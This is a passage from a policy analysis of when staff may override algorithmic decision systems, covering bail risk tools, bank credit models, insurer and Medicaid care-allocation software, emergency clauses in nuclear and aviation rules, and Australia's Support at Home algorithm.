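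Whether to hide the source of each opinion from the adjudicator is a harder choice. Hiding it prevents the adjudicator from favouring or discounting an opinion because it came from the software, or dismissing a nurse's objection because of her rank. But the source can be useful information, for instance if the software is known to perform badly on dialysis patients. Adjudicators could record a provisional view from the evidence alone, then see the sources and decide whether to change it. This will often be impossible in an emergency, because the physician can see who is objecting.

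The deadline should depend on how much a delay would harm the patient or the project. NASA's provision for urgent cases is a good model because it allows the decision to be made on time and the paperwork to be completed later.

Writing down reasons takes time too, but nobody can check a decision without them. A ruling of "follow the protocol" could mean that the physician examined the woman and thought the fluids were safe, or that nobody told the physician about the catheter. "Catheter noted; give 250 millilitres, then listen to her lungs" would take a few seconds to write. Hart would then know that the physician had understood his objection, and whoever looked after the woman an hour later would know what to watch for.

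## Rules that require staff to follow the system

A physician who wants to give 250 millilitres instead of the full dose needs the power to depart from the protocol. Many organisations restrict or remove that power by enforcing compliance, which means using a rule, a target or a technical lock to make staff follow the system's advice. An expert can still object, but the stricter the arrangement, the less likely her objection is to change what happens in the current case.

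### Why organisations enforce compliance

Managers often want similar cases to end the same way, whoever is on duty, because outcomes can otherwise depend on where a case is heard. In Kentucky, some counties required money up front from most people arrested on minor charges, while others mainly used bail that defendants owed only if they missed court or offended again (Albright, 2025, *No Money Bail, No Problems?*). According to *Justice on a Budget*, only 17 per cent of defendants in Boyd County got out of jail without a financial condition in 2018.

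A system treats people alike if they differ only in ways it doesn't record. For example, a protocol that gives the same fluids to every patient with low blood pressure treats a dialysis patient as if her kidneys worked. A formula also depends on human judgement, because somebody has to choose its cut-offs. *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare* (Osman, Paul and Weil, 2025) reports on five state algorithms that decide who can receive home care under Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The algorithms gave significantly different results for the same person under the same federal requirement.

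Cost is another reason. Osman and colleagues write that a state can adjust these algorithms to control spending without changing its written regulations. In Nebraska, they obtained minutes of meetings in which consultants offered to adjust the algorithm so that fewer of the people already receiving care would qualify. Osman and colleagues campaign against any automation in this area, but the minutes are good evidence regardless of who publishes them.

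A state can't spend without limit, and rationing by formula may well be fairer than giving the most help to whoever argues hardest. But when the state presents a budget as a measurement of need, a nurse who objects that her patient needs more help can't win, because need didn't determine the amount. An organisation limited by money should say so, and then people can argue about the budget with whoever sets it.

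Organisations also enforce compliance because they distrust their staff's discretion. Slobogin (2023), in *Presumptive Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, argues that well-validated instruments should dictate most bail outcomes because they are likely to be more accurate than judges. Much of the evidence in "How often the objecting expert is right" supports him, but that section also includes the call workers in Allegheny County, who corrected some badly wrong scores before anyone knew that the software had a fault. Accuracy is an argument only for restricting overrides. An organisation can forbid its staff to act on their objections and still read them, which takes little effort and may reveal the next fault.

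A manager who enforces a rule can tell an auditor exactly what decided each case, but this may shift blame without adding accountability. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) studies judges in Kentucky, who had been seeing a prediction of each defendant's risk. From June 2011, they also received a recommendation not to require money bail if the risk was below a cut-off. The prediction stayed the same, so the recommendation should have made no difference if judges had cared only about information. Instead, the share of lenient decisions in those cases rose by 10 to 15 percentage points.

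Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from some of the blame if a released defendant committed a violent crime, because part of it would go to the legislature that designed the recommendation. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. If it is right, enforced compliance lets staff blame the rule and lets the rule's designers blame the staff who applied it. If the organisation still blames a clinician for the outcome, that clinician is in Woods's double-bind, without even a nominal power to override the system.

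### Comply or explain in Kentucky

According to *Judging Risk*, states have made criminal justice risk instruments advisory. Kentucky's 2011 law formally went further by making release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. A judge who wanted something else had to give a reason, though a brief one was enough.

If judges had always followed the default, the share of these defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation. It rose by four points, from 63 to 67 per cent, but the comparison is rough because those two percentages describe all defendants in Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of the law. The median judge granted release without money bail to 37 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants, and so rejected the default nearly two-thirds of the time.

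The law changed what judges ordered at first. In the months after it took effect, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to Stevenson's study, as reported by The Intercept (2020). By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges were "going back to their prior ways".

The antibiotic trials described earlier found that asking for a written justification reduced inappropriate prescribing, but the effect of a similar requirement faded in Kentucky. One possible reason is that giving a justification took too little effort. Kentucky judges typically decide within a few minutes, after a pretrial officer has phoned with the details, and giving a stock phrase such as "flight risk" adds almost no work. Another is that judges faced more pressure to detain people than to release them,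 because a mistaken release can end up in the newspaper while a needless detention stays hidden.

Albright found that the default also widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because judges with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. Even when a comply-or-explain rule applies to all staff, its effects depend on which of them choose to explain a departure.

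Neither Albright's results nor Stevenson's show how many of the departures were mistakes. Comparing the reasons given for the departures with what happened to the defendants might have helped to answer that. European regulators ask banks to make roughly this kind of comparison.

### Monitored overrides in European banks

A European bank can use its own statistical models to grade borrowers by their risk of default if its regulator gives permission. The grades help determine how much capital the bank must hold against its loans. A loan officer who raises a borrower's grade can make the loan cheaper for the bank, so regulators have good reason to ask why she raised it.

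The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation allows staff to override either the model's inputs or its output, on these terms:

1. The bank sets out in writing the situations in which staff may override, and who may approve it.
2. It records each override and the person responsible.
3. It analyses how the overridden loans perform, including a separate analysis for each person responsible.

The regulation also calls for human judgement to take account of relevant information the model leaves out, as in broken-leg cases. Under guidelines the European Banking Authority issued in 2017, each bank should set a maximum acceptable rate of overrides for every model and act if staff exceed it. If there are many overrides, the bank should improve the model.

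Suppose a model gives each of 200 small firms a 2 per cent chance of default, and loan officers downgrade all of them because they know something the model doesn't, such as the loss of a major customer. The model's estimate implies about four defaults, so if 14 firms default, the officers' information was valuable. The bank can make this comparison if it still lends to the firms, because it then sees which ones default. A court can't see how a defendant it kept in jail would have behaved if released.

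The analysis is much weaker for each individual officer. If an officer has downgraded ten of these firms, the expected number of defaults is 0.2 if the model was right and 0.7 if she was, and she will probably see none either way. Finding out whether she has good judgement would take years of overrides. Until then, her personal record may do more to make her cautious than to inform anyone (see "What objecting costs the expert").

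### Adherence targets at naviHealth

A target can force staff to follow a system's advice even if it isn't part of any rule about overrides. naviHealth, owned by the insurer UnitedHealth Group, managed patients' care after they left hospital. Many of these patients belonged to Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's insurance for older people. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, compared each patient with earlier ones to estimate how long the patient would need in a nursing home or rehabilitation unit.

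In November 2023, STAT, a health news site, reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the length the software predicted, and later within 1 per cent. UnitedHealth replied that the software was only a guide and did not make coverage decisions.

For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. A company might instead apply such a target to each employee's average. If a case manager has 50 patients with predicted stays of 20 days each, the predictions add up to 1,000 days, so she has 10 days to spare. One patient who needs two extra weeks after a fall would use up all 10 and four more. On paper, the case manager could still depart from the prediction whenever she judged it right, but she would have no days left for the next patient who needed extra time, however good the reason, unless someone else went home early.

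Targets also make it harder to judge the predictions. If staff end coverage close to the predicted day, patients tend to leave around then, so the predictions look accurate. A model later trained on those stays would pick up the effects of its own target.

Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota the same month. They alleged that more than 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed, and that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appealed. Even if both figures are right, the first is a poor guide to the error rate across all denials, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. The second is more worrying, because appeals could then correct only a tiny share of any mistakes.

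In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. He allowed claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to continue, because the insurance documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The ruling did not settle whether they had made them, which depends on how much freedom an employee has when she signs the decision but her performance target includes the software's number.

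### Arkansas and the removal of discretion

Arkansas went further and took the decision away from its nurses. Until 2016, a nurse who visited a disabled person at home used her own judgement to decide how many hours of paid help the person would get. The state then introduced an algorithm. An assessor asked a long series of questions, the software sorted the person into a group based on the answers, and that group determined the number of hours. Nearly half of the people on the programme had their hours cut, according to Osman and colleagues.

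The Verge reported in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32 under the new system. It also reported that an assessor had recorded no foot problems for one person because that person's foot had been amputated. A nurse with discretion could have disregarded that answer and set the hours properly, but the new system included it in the calculation.

Lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas challenged the system in court and, during the case, found that the software had mishandled cerebral palsy, leaving some people with too few hours. They won because the state had not properly notified the public of the change, not because of this error. The state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the algorithm in 2017, and a judge struck down the rule in 2018. Arkansas therefore remained free to introduce another algorithm if it followed the correct procedure.

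WBUR's *States use algorithms to determine who gets at-home care through Medicaid* (2025) reports that many states now rely on algorithms designed by private contractors. Osman and colleagues point out that winning an individual appeal doesn't change the algorithm. The next person with the same problem therefore has to appeal too.

When staff can't depart from a rule in individual cases, an expert's best chance is to object to the rule while it is still a draft. In 2018, Missouri's Medicaid agency published a draft of a new home-care algorithm. Upturn, the research and advocacy group where Osman and colleagues work, helped lawyers and care providers test it before it took effect. They projected that more than half of the people already receiving care would lose it. The agency revised the algorithm, and the final version removed far fewer people, although some long-time recipients still lost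 their care.

Removing discretion can also work reasonably well. Between 2013 and 2017, Kentucky phased in a programme that released some defendants automatically, without a judge. It covered people with low risk scores who were charged with non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours such as shoplifting. Albright compared them with ineligible defendants in the same counties. Release without any form of bail rose by 50 percentage points, far more than it had under the 2011 recommendation, though for a narrower group. The eligible defendants spent over 40 per cent fewer hours in jail.

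Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points. Rearrests rose by 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. Across the group, there were 26 fewer days of detention for each extra missed court appearance. The results were less favorable for defendants who would otherwise have had to pay money bail. For every ten of them spared a longer stay in jail, one more person was rearrested.

Automation was about equally complete in Kentucky and Arkansas, but it is much easier to defend in Kentucky. There, only lenient decisions in minor cases were automatic, and a judge decided the rest. If the system was wrong about a shoplifter, the usual result was a missed hearing, which the court would notice and could reschedule. Arkansas made cuts binding for everyone on its programme, including people with severe disabilities, so mistakes harmed people who couldn't get out of bed without help.

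### Clauses that allow staff to break a strict rule

Some organisations need strict rules but know that following them will occasionally be dangerous. They can keep the rules and state when staff may break them.

Nuclear power plants in the United States operate under licences with detailed technical limits. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.54(x), lets a plant depart from them if three conditions hold:

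1. There is an emergency, and the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety.
2. The action is reasonable.
3. No permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent.

A licensed senior operator must approve the departure beforehand, and the plant must report it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as soon as practical and within an hour. Because the rule's wording is "immediately apparent," an investigator who finds a better option after a week's study hasn't shown that the operator broke the rule.

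Pilots have more freedom. Under 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command is the final authority on the operation of the aircraft, and may deviate from the flight rules as far as an in-flight emergency requires. The pilot doesn't need anyone's approval, probably because there may be no one else there to give it. The pilot must report the deviation in writing only if the aviation authority requests it.

Both regulations cover departures from rules rather than from software, but a hospital could borrow their structure for a sepsis protocol. A clause might allow a nurse to withhold a treatment if it appears likely to cause serious and immediate harm and the nurse sees no safe way to follow the protocol. It might also require the nurse to call a physician at once. Adam Hart could have relied on this clause when he saw the dialysis catheter, unless a slow drip counted as a safe way to follow the protocol.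 In that case, the clause would have led to the treatment in the Euronews version of his story.

An emergency clause is less useful when the harm builds up slowly. Tammy Dobbs lost 24 hours of help a week, but no single day would have looked like the kind of emergency that happens in a reactor or a cockpit. The clause also doesn't help a nurse who is uneasy but can't yet say what the danger is.

### What the law requires

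The EU's AI Act contains the broadest right to depart from a system's advice, but that right doesn't apply yet. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can reject the output, decide not to use the system, or stop it safely with a button or similar procedure. Providers must also enable those people to stay aware of automation bias. These rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law has moved the date to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and decisions on public benefits, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

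Article 14 mostly concerns what the software must make possible. A system with a prominent override button could comply even if the employer expects staff never to use it. Article 26 partly addresses this problem by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A regulator could plausibly argue that an employee with a 1 per cent target lacks that authority, though nobody can have tested the argument yet.

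Under California's SB 1120, which has applied to health insurers since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent to judge the clinical issues may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Any software involved must consider the patient's own history and circumstances, not only group data. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws in 2025 that also restrict insurers' use of AI to refuse care. These laws require a human to make the decision but barely address the pressure on that person. They would probably not have protected naviHealth's Medicare Advantage patients, since federal law governs those plans.

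The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025), a bill introduced by Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, would require health care employers to let professionals override a system's output promptly if they judge this appropriate for the patient. It would forbid employers to punish them for doing so. The bill covers staff who decide on coverage for health plans as well as those who treat patients, so it would apply to jobs like those at naviHealth. Employers would also have to set up a committee, with at least as many non-managers as managers, that would meet every quarter and suggest improvements.

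National Nurses United supports the bill, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases. But in mid-2026, Modern Action still listed the bill's referral to a Senate committee as its latest action.

The bill conflicts with European banking law on one point. It would stop employers from sharing data on how often an identifiable professional follows or overrides the system, except when informing patients or in legal proceedings. European banks have to analyse overrides person by person. The bill would protect a nurse from a manager who wants to know why she overrides the system so often, but it might also hide the fact that she is usually right.

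### What hospital policies say

Hospitals have begun to write their own rules. Kansas Health Institute's *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) offers advice to hospitals drafting a policy, which may differ from what hospitals do. It advises most hospitals to let clinicians override any AI alert without penalty, and warns against workflows that implicitly penalise clinicians for doing so. The guide says that a clinician's judgement should prevail when it differs from a diagnostic tool's output. It also recommends that the chief medical officer review patterns of overrides, because many overrides of one alert may mean that its threshold is wrong.

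The guide also advises hospitals to name a person for staff to call when an output looks wrong. Its example is "charge nurse, then CMO" (chief medical officer). In Hart's case, the charge nurse was the one insisting on the fluids, and Hart probably would not have phoned the chief medical officer while the drip was ready.

University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Protections Policy* (2026), which is already in force and also covers the hospital group Nebraska Medicine, says that AI may not replace clinicians as the final decision-maker. Staff must review output before acting on it, and report concerns. An oversight committee can then recommend changes or suspend use of the system. The policy has no procedure for suspending the advice in a single case while someone looks into it.

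The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), which represents specialists in health information, argues in its *Proposed Policy Positions* that "clinician checks output" is not enough, because the clinician has limited information and may not understand the algorithm. It wants human oversight of a tool's design, approval and use with patients, as well as monitoring after deployment. It also prefers federal law to a patchwork of state laws. The call for broader oversight is a useful corrective to policies that put the whole burden on the nurse using the tool. But the positions do not mention penalties for overriding a tool's advice, and a well-designed approval process won't help a clinician who is afraid to use her own judgement.

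The table shows how these texts apply to a nurse in Hart's position when the alert follows simple rules, as the one at Northern Light Health does.

| Text | Does it cover a rule-based alert? | What the nurse could do before the fluids start |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (not yet in force for these systems) | Probably not, if people wrote all the rules | Disregard or override the output, if the hospital has given her that authority |
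| Right to Override Act (U.S. Senate, not passed) | Yes, it includes algorithms based on clinical guidelines | Override, within her scope of practice |
| Template guide (Kansas Health Institute) | Sepsis prediction models, yes; simple rules are less clear | Override without penalty, and call the named contact |
| Nebraska policy (University of Nebraska Medical Center) | No, it excludes rule-based systems that do not learn or infer | Raise a concern through another policy, if there is one |
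| Proposed positions (AMIA) | Mainly AI-enabled tools | Accept, modify or override, with no set procedure |

None of them describes a hold like the one Hart improvised. The exclusion of rule-based systems is also odd from a patient's point of view, because a rule that omits dialysis can do as much harm as a neural network that omits it.

### What a policy has to settle

An organisation that writes its own rule should first define what the rule covers. It should name both the software and the actions that follow from the software's output. Otherwise, a nurse in Hart's position with the right to override "the AI" might be free to dispute the sepsis flag but not the fluids it leads to.

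A rule can make it easier to depart from the advice in one direction than in the other. Kentucky automated only release, so a judge still had to consider anyone the state might detain. Similarly, a home-care agency could let nurses add a few hours of care on their own authority but require a second signature to cut any. The extra hours would cost money, and a nurse who added them for every patient would cost the agency a lot. But the agency would know what it was paying for, and could compare her patients with her colleagues' before tightening the rule.

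Limits on how often staff can override the system are riskier than they look. In the earlier example, the system gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and the expert objects to 30 of those errors and to 95 of the correct answers. Suppose her objections take effect at once but the organisation allows only 50 overrides.

| Situation | No overrides | 50 overrides, chosen at random from her objections | Unlimited overrides |
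|---|---|---|---|
| The system errs in 5% of cases | 5% | 7.6% | 11.5% |
| A fault raises this to 20% | 20% | 19% | 16% |

While the system works, the quota limits the harm the expert can do. It may even help if she can tell which of her objections are strongest. Using all 30 correct objections and only 20 mistaken ones would bring the error rate down to 4 per cent. But when the system develops a fault, the same quota stops her from correcting most of the errors she catches. A quota is safer as an alarm. When overrides pass the limit, someone should examine the system and the staff, and staff should be able to keep objecting in the meantime.

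The reviewer should be someone other than the person who gave the order or has to meet the target. It is harder to decide whether the reviewer should see the names of staff who override the system. A court could not have identified the few bail judges who did better than the algorithm without names, but staff who are named may start to follow advice they think is wrong. One compromise is to give the names only to a small unit outside the line of management, which tells each clinician how her own overrides turned out and gives managers only the totals. This arrangement might still need an exception if the Right to Override Act or a similar bill became law.

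The policy should also specify what triggers a mandatory change to the system, who has the authority to make it and how soon they must make it. A high override rate is one trigger, as in the European banking guidelines. But an adherence target may keep overrides close to zero even when the system's advice is wrong, so the reviewer also needs to check a random sample of cases in which staff complied. Some faults need fixing before the override rate rises. If a reviewer confirms that the sepsis protocol takes no account of dialysis, the hospital should change it after the first objection, because another dialysis patient with a catheter may arrive the same night.

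## Australia's home-care algorithm, which assessors may not override

Australia pays for older people's home care through Support at Home, a programme that began on 1 November 2025. By the end of June 2026, more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages of care and over 106,000 were waiting for their approved level, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. As in Arkansas, an assessor asks the questions and an algorithm sets the amount of help. An assessor who thinks the algorithm has given someone too little cannot change the result. Within 13 months of the launch, the federal ombudsman and a Senate committee had both called for a law allowing assessors to do so.

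### From the interview to the funding level

Assessors record their interviews in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) overview* (2023) lists 13 sections. Under the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026), non-clinical staff may carry out home support assessments, but comprehensive assessments are assigned to clinical staff.

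Two sources explain what happens to the answers. One is the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), part of a set of internal papers that the department released under freedom of information law. The other is officials' evidence to a Senate hearing, as reported in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. An assessment has five steps:

1. Interview: the assessor questions the older person and uses whichever of 11 clinically validated tests apply.
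2. Funding level: an algorithm looks at what the person can do, how well they are already getting the help they need, and "compounding factors" that make their case more complex than those of people with similar abilities.
3. Priority: a separate algorithm puts the person in a priority category for Support at Home.
4. Support plan: the assessor and the older person plan services within that level of funding.
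5. Decision: an assessment delegate, who holds the legal power to approve services, checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly and approves the result.

For someone with complex needs, an assessment can take up to three hours. Assessors carry out about 24 per cent of assessments by phone.

Support at Home has eight levels, which pay from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A result one level too low can cost a person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. (The article labels some of these amounts as US dollars, apparently by mistake.)

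Assessors can also type notes, but the algorithm doesn't use them. Julia Atkinson, a department official, told senators that including the notes was "not practical" and that they help the assessor write the support plan. David Pocock, an independent senator, asked how important the notes could be if they had no effect on the level of care or the priority. They resemble the unused entries that Woods criticised in medical software, although a person does read them, only to decide how to spend an amount the algorithm has already fixed.

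### How assessors lost the override

The department tried a prototype with 2,000 clients in 2021. The next year, assessors used the tool with actors in a "Living Lab" overseen by Flinders University. From April to July 2023, 22 organisations completed 22,002 real assessments with it. Atkinson told the hearing that assessors could override the result during the trials.

The department then hired Taylor Fry, a consultancy, to check whether the 2023 data were fit for purpose. Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data could support a classification that would operate alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25. It said it would be prudent to run such a system for a period without letting it affect funding. The scope of its review did not include whether the system would perform well enough to replace the human decision-maker.

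Taylor Fry also found gaps in the data. Under 3 per cent of people in the trial completed the depression scale or either of the two incontinence scales, probably because few met the criteria for them. Assessors rarely used the memory tests until the department reminded them partway through.

The department often points out that it built the algorithm on data from more than 22,000 assessments, but this doesn't show that the algorithm is accurate enough to use without an override. Aged Care Guide reports an admission at a Senate hearing that the department never trialled the algorithm before its rollout. The admission is consistent with the department's account if the trials used earlier versions of the algorithm, as the Ombudsman later found.

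In the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, the government decided to remove the override. When asked who made the decision, Greg Pugh, another senior official, said only that it was "made by government". The tool came into use on 1 July 2024, according to Compass' *Single Assessment Fact sheet for older people*, but the ban on overriding it took effect only with the new Aged Care Act on 1 November 2025.

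Officials planned to phone the assessment organisations the day before that date. Their talking points describe a change to the assessment manual, which the department was publishing the same day. Assessors could still override the algorithm to recommend short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care, or a place in a residential home. They could no longer change the level of someone's ongoing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4. According to the papers, this restriction followed from section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules, which sets the criteria for each level.

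At that point, the software itself does not seem to have prevented overrides. According to the same papers, an assessor who overrode a classification would see a prompt for a reason. The department would monitor these overrides and raise any that broke the guidance with the assessor's organisation as part of managing its contract, though it promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first. The law and the organisations' contracts therefore barred overrides, and the department could have used the prompt to collect assessors' objections.

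### Why the department wanted a locked system

Pugh told the hearing that the old system had given assessors so much discretion that people with similar needs received "vastly different outcomes", depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors put about 20 to 25 per cent of home care packages at level 4, the highest level under the old system, but in some jurisdictions they put up to 60 per cent there. Pugh also cited A$4 billion in unspent funds as a sign that assessors had given some people more than they needed.

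The regional gap is the stronger evidence. Some of it may reflect differences in need, because a region with few services might assess people only once they are very frail, but a gap that large is hard to explain by need alone. The unspent money is harder to interpret, because people may be unable to spend their funds when no provider has staff available. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, later gave a similar explanation for an A$1.4 billion underspend, according to Head Topics.

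Officials also denied that a locked system left assessors nothing to decide. Atkinson said that the assessor's decision was to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers described the person accurately. On this view, assessors use their expertise in the answers. The experiment in which spare-parts merchants corrected the software's forecasts gives this view some support.

But correcting an answer helps only if one of the tool's questions covers the fact that matters. An assessor who notices anything else can record it only in a note. Locking the result also doesn't make the answers consistent, because two assessors may disagree about how well the same woman can wash herself. Assessors may be tempted to adjust an answer to get the level they think is right, much as some clinicians seem to have entered false values to avoid a hard stop. An organisation that allows overrides can at least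 see where its staff disagree with the result.

### Objections from designers, assessors and families

HelloCare (2026), a news site about aged care, reports that Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the final system a betrayal of the group's intention to build a tool that took account of assessors' notes and adjustments. It also reports that the department had told assessors they would be able to apply their clinical judgement to the algorithm's results. The trials seem to support this, since assessors could do so then.

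Assessors are among those who have complained about the system. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* criticises the department for forbidding assessors to correct the tool's mistakes and then blaming those mistakes on what the assessors entered. This is very close to Woods's double-bind, except that the assessors don't have even nominal power to reject the result. The department is right that bad answers produce bad results, but assessors can't prevent the bad results that a flawed formula produces from accurate answers.

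The Hindustan Times article criticises how the government developed the formula. It argues that the best approach would have been to find out what care people needed and then check whether those who received it did well. Instead, experts estimated how much support someone with a given set of answers would need. The article points out that no public evidence shows that the algorithm predicts either the services people need or how they fare. It also argues that the 11 tests each have some error, which compounds when the tool combines them. The compounding is less certain, because errors in separate tests can partly cancel out.

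Peter Willcocks, who sits on the government's aged care advisory panel, has compared the system to Robodebt, an earlier automated government scheme that miscalculated many welfare debts. MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, wants assessors to be able to override clearly wrong results. It cites the geriatricians' professional society, which has said the algorithm is not clinically robust. Any assessment of what people can do today may serve people poorly if their condition is getting worse quickly, because they may need much more help by the time their funding arrives.

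Families describe similar problems. The petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* describes a person whose brain tumour affects balance and muscle strength. This person was at level 3 of 4 under the old system, but after a reassessment the algorithm assigned level 3 of 8, and the couple could no longer afford the physiotherapy that helped the person keep walking. Another family complained to the Ombudsman about the case of their mother, who has a progressive neurological disease. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reports that she faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite considerable needs.

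Neither case proves the algorithm was wrong. The department could reply that the old system had been too generous to the person with the tumour, or that other people needed help more urgently than the mother did. An assessor who had met them would be well placed to judge whether those replies were true, but the system does not collect the assessor's opinion.

### What the review figures can show

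An older person who disagrees with a classification, or a registered supporter acting for them, has 28 days from the decision notice to ask the department in writing for a review. By the time of the Senate hearing, which seems to be the one dated 1 April 2026 in Parliament of Australia's *Public Hearings*, the department had registered about 800 review requests since November. It had finalised 181 and changed the decision in 24 of them, or 13 per cent.

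Aged Care Guide later reported a larger set of outcomes:

| Outcome | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed | 92 | 17% |
| Varied or set aside | 132 | 24% |
| Withdrawn | 215 | 40% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 19% |
| Total | 541 | 100% |

Excluding withdrawn and invalid requests, reviewers changed 132 of 224 decisions, or 59 per cent. It is probably fairer to compare the earlier 13 per cent with 24 per cent than with 59, because the 181 finalised requests may have included withdrawn and invalid ones. A rise from 13 to 24 per cent is still substantial.

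Many of the decisions people challenged were changed on review, but these figures don't measure how often the algorithm is wrong. The department reports more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If assessments continued at a similar pace, only about one in 100 led to a request for review in the first five months. As with naviHealth's appeals, the people who asked for a review probably had stronger cases than most. But some people with equally strong cases won't have asked, because they were too ill or didn't know how the algorithm had reached its result.

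The figures also don't separate mistakes in the answers from faults in the algorithm. According to the department's papers, the rules do not allow an ongoing classification that differs from the tool's result. If the same rules bind reviewers, they can correct a wrong answer, but when the answers are correct they may have to affirm a level that is far too low for the person. Some of the 92 affirmed decisions could therefore be clinically wrong.

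Officials couldn't tell the hearing how many times delegates had challenged the algorithm's result. The department could have measured how often assessors disagreed with the algorithm, while keeping control of the funding, by asking each assessor to enter the level they would have chosen before the software displayed its own. This would have given it a comparison for every assessment, not just the few that families disputed. It could then have sent a random sample of the cases where the two levels differed to clinicians who knew neither answer.

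### What the Ombudsman found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began looking into the assessments in April 2026. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) noted that he was examining complaints about the tool, not the algorithm itself. His 104-page report was published on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people got a wrong one.

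Anderson found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. He especially criticised officials for setting up legal rules without understanding important parts of them, and said that perhaps they still didn't, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. He also said that many of the outcomes were inappropriate, but he was judging the concerns raised with him, so this isn't an error rate.

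His other main criticisms were:

- Trials and consultation: the department's public statements gave the impression that it had tested and consulted on the current system, but that work concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.
- Transparency: the public could not find out how an assessor's answers produced a result. The department had not complied with two recommendations from the public inquiry into Robodebt, one on explaining automated decisions and publishing the rules behind them, the other on having a body to audit them.
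- Oversight of assessors: the department had not made sure that assessment organisations met the quality-control terms of their contracts, or checked that all assessors had the clinical qualifications they were supposed to have, as UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports.
- Complaints: the department made too little use of them to detect faults.

Anderson said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department explained more about it. A year earlier, an official had written in one of the internal papers that it was "not a black box model" and that outside experts could examine it. The official meant that the algorithm consists of rules and equations that an expert could follow. But the Aged Care Rules describe only the first two parts of the calculation and leave out the equations for the compounding factors, so an expert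 could not have followed the full calculation from them. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use it to reproduce a result.

Of his 10 recommendations, the most important for assessors was to change the law to let delegates substitute their own decision when the algorithm's result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation, without committing to act on it.

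The finding about qualifications complicates that recommendation. The case for an override depends on assessors knowing something that the algorithm doesn't account for, and a government that hasn't checked its assessors' qualifications can't be confident that they do. It could fix this fairly easily by letting only assessors with verified qualifications override the algorithm.

### The override bill and the escalation pathway

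Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on health and aged care, introduced the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill in 2026. According to the petition, the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives. A petition is weak evidence of what happened in parliament, but a Senate committee was still calling for a change in the law in late November, so the bill had evidently not taken effect by then.

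The government has preferred an escalation pathway, through which assessors can refer to the department any result they think is wrong. UA.News says the government announced this in July 2026, while Social Mag says 16 October. In late October, the government expected the pathway to open in January 2027, for exceptional circumstances only. Anderson welcomed it but doubted it would be enough.

Ministers have also ordered an independent review of how the system sets funding levels and priorities, which they expect to publish and table in Parliament in the first half of 2027. If the reviewers compare the algorithm's results with clinicians' judgements and with what later happened to people, they could supply the evidence about its accuracy that neither the trials nor the Ombudsman provided.

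In November 2026, the Senate committee published its interim report on Support at Home, with 19 recommendations (Cedar News, *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed*, 26 November 2026). One was an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override both algorithms at the point of assessment. Labor senators, whose party is in government, reserved their position until the final report. The committee has extended its inquiry to November 2027, so the law could easily stay as it is for another year.

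### Override by the assessor or referral to the department

The Ombudsman and the committee want a power to override the algorithm, while the government is offering a referral. The table compares both with the review that older people can already request. For simplicity, it treats the assessor and the delegate as one person.

| | Assessor overrides | Assessor refers to the department | Older person requests a review |
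|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate | Depends on the department's backlog | Starts only after the decision |
| Consistency | Depends on each assessor's judgement | Better, if one small team decides | Better among those who ask, but many don't |
| Workload | A written reason, plus later audits | A written case and a second decision | A second decision, usually by someone who has not met the person |
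| Who has to act | The assessor | The assessor, then the department | The older person or a supporter |

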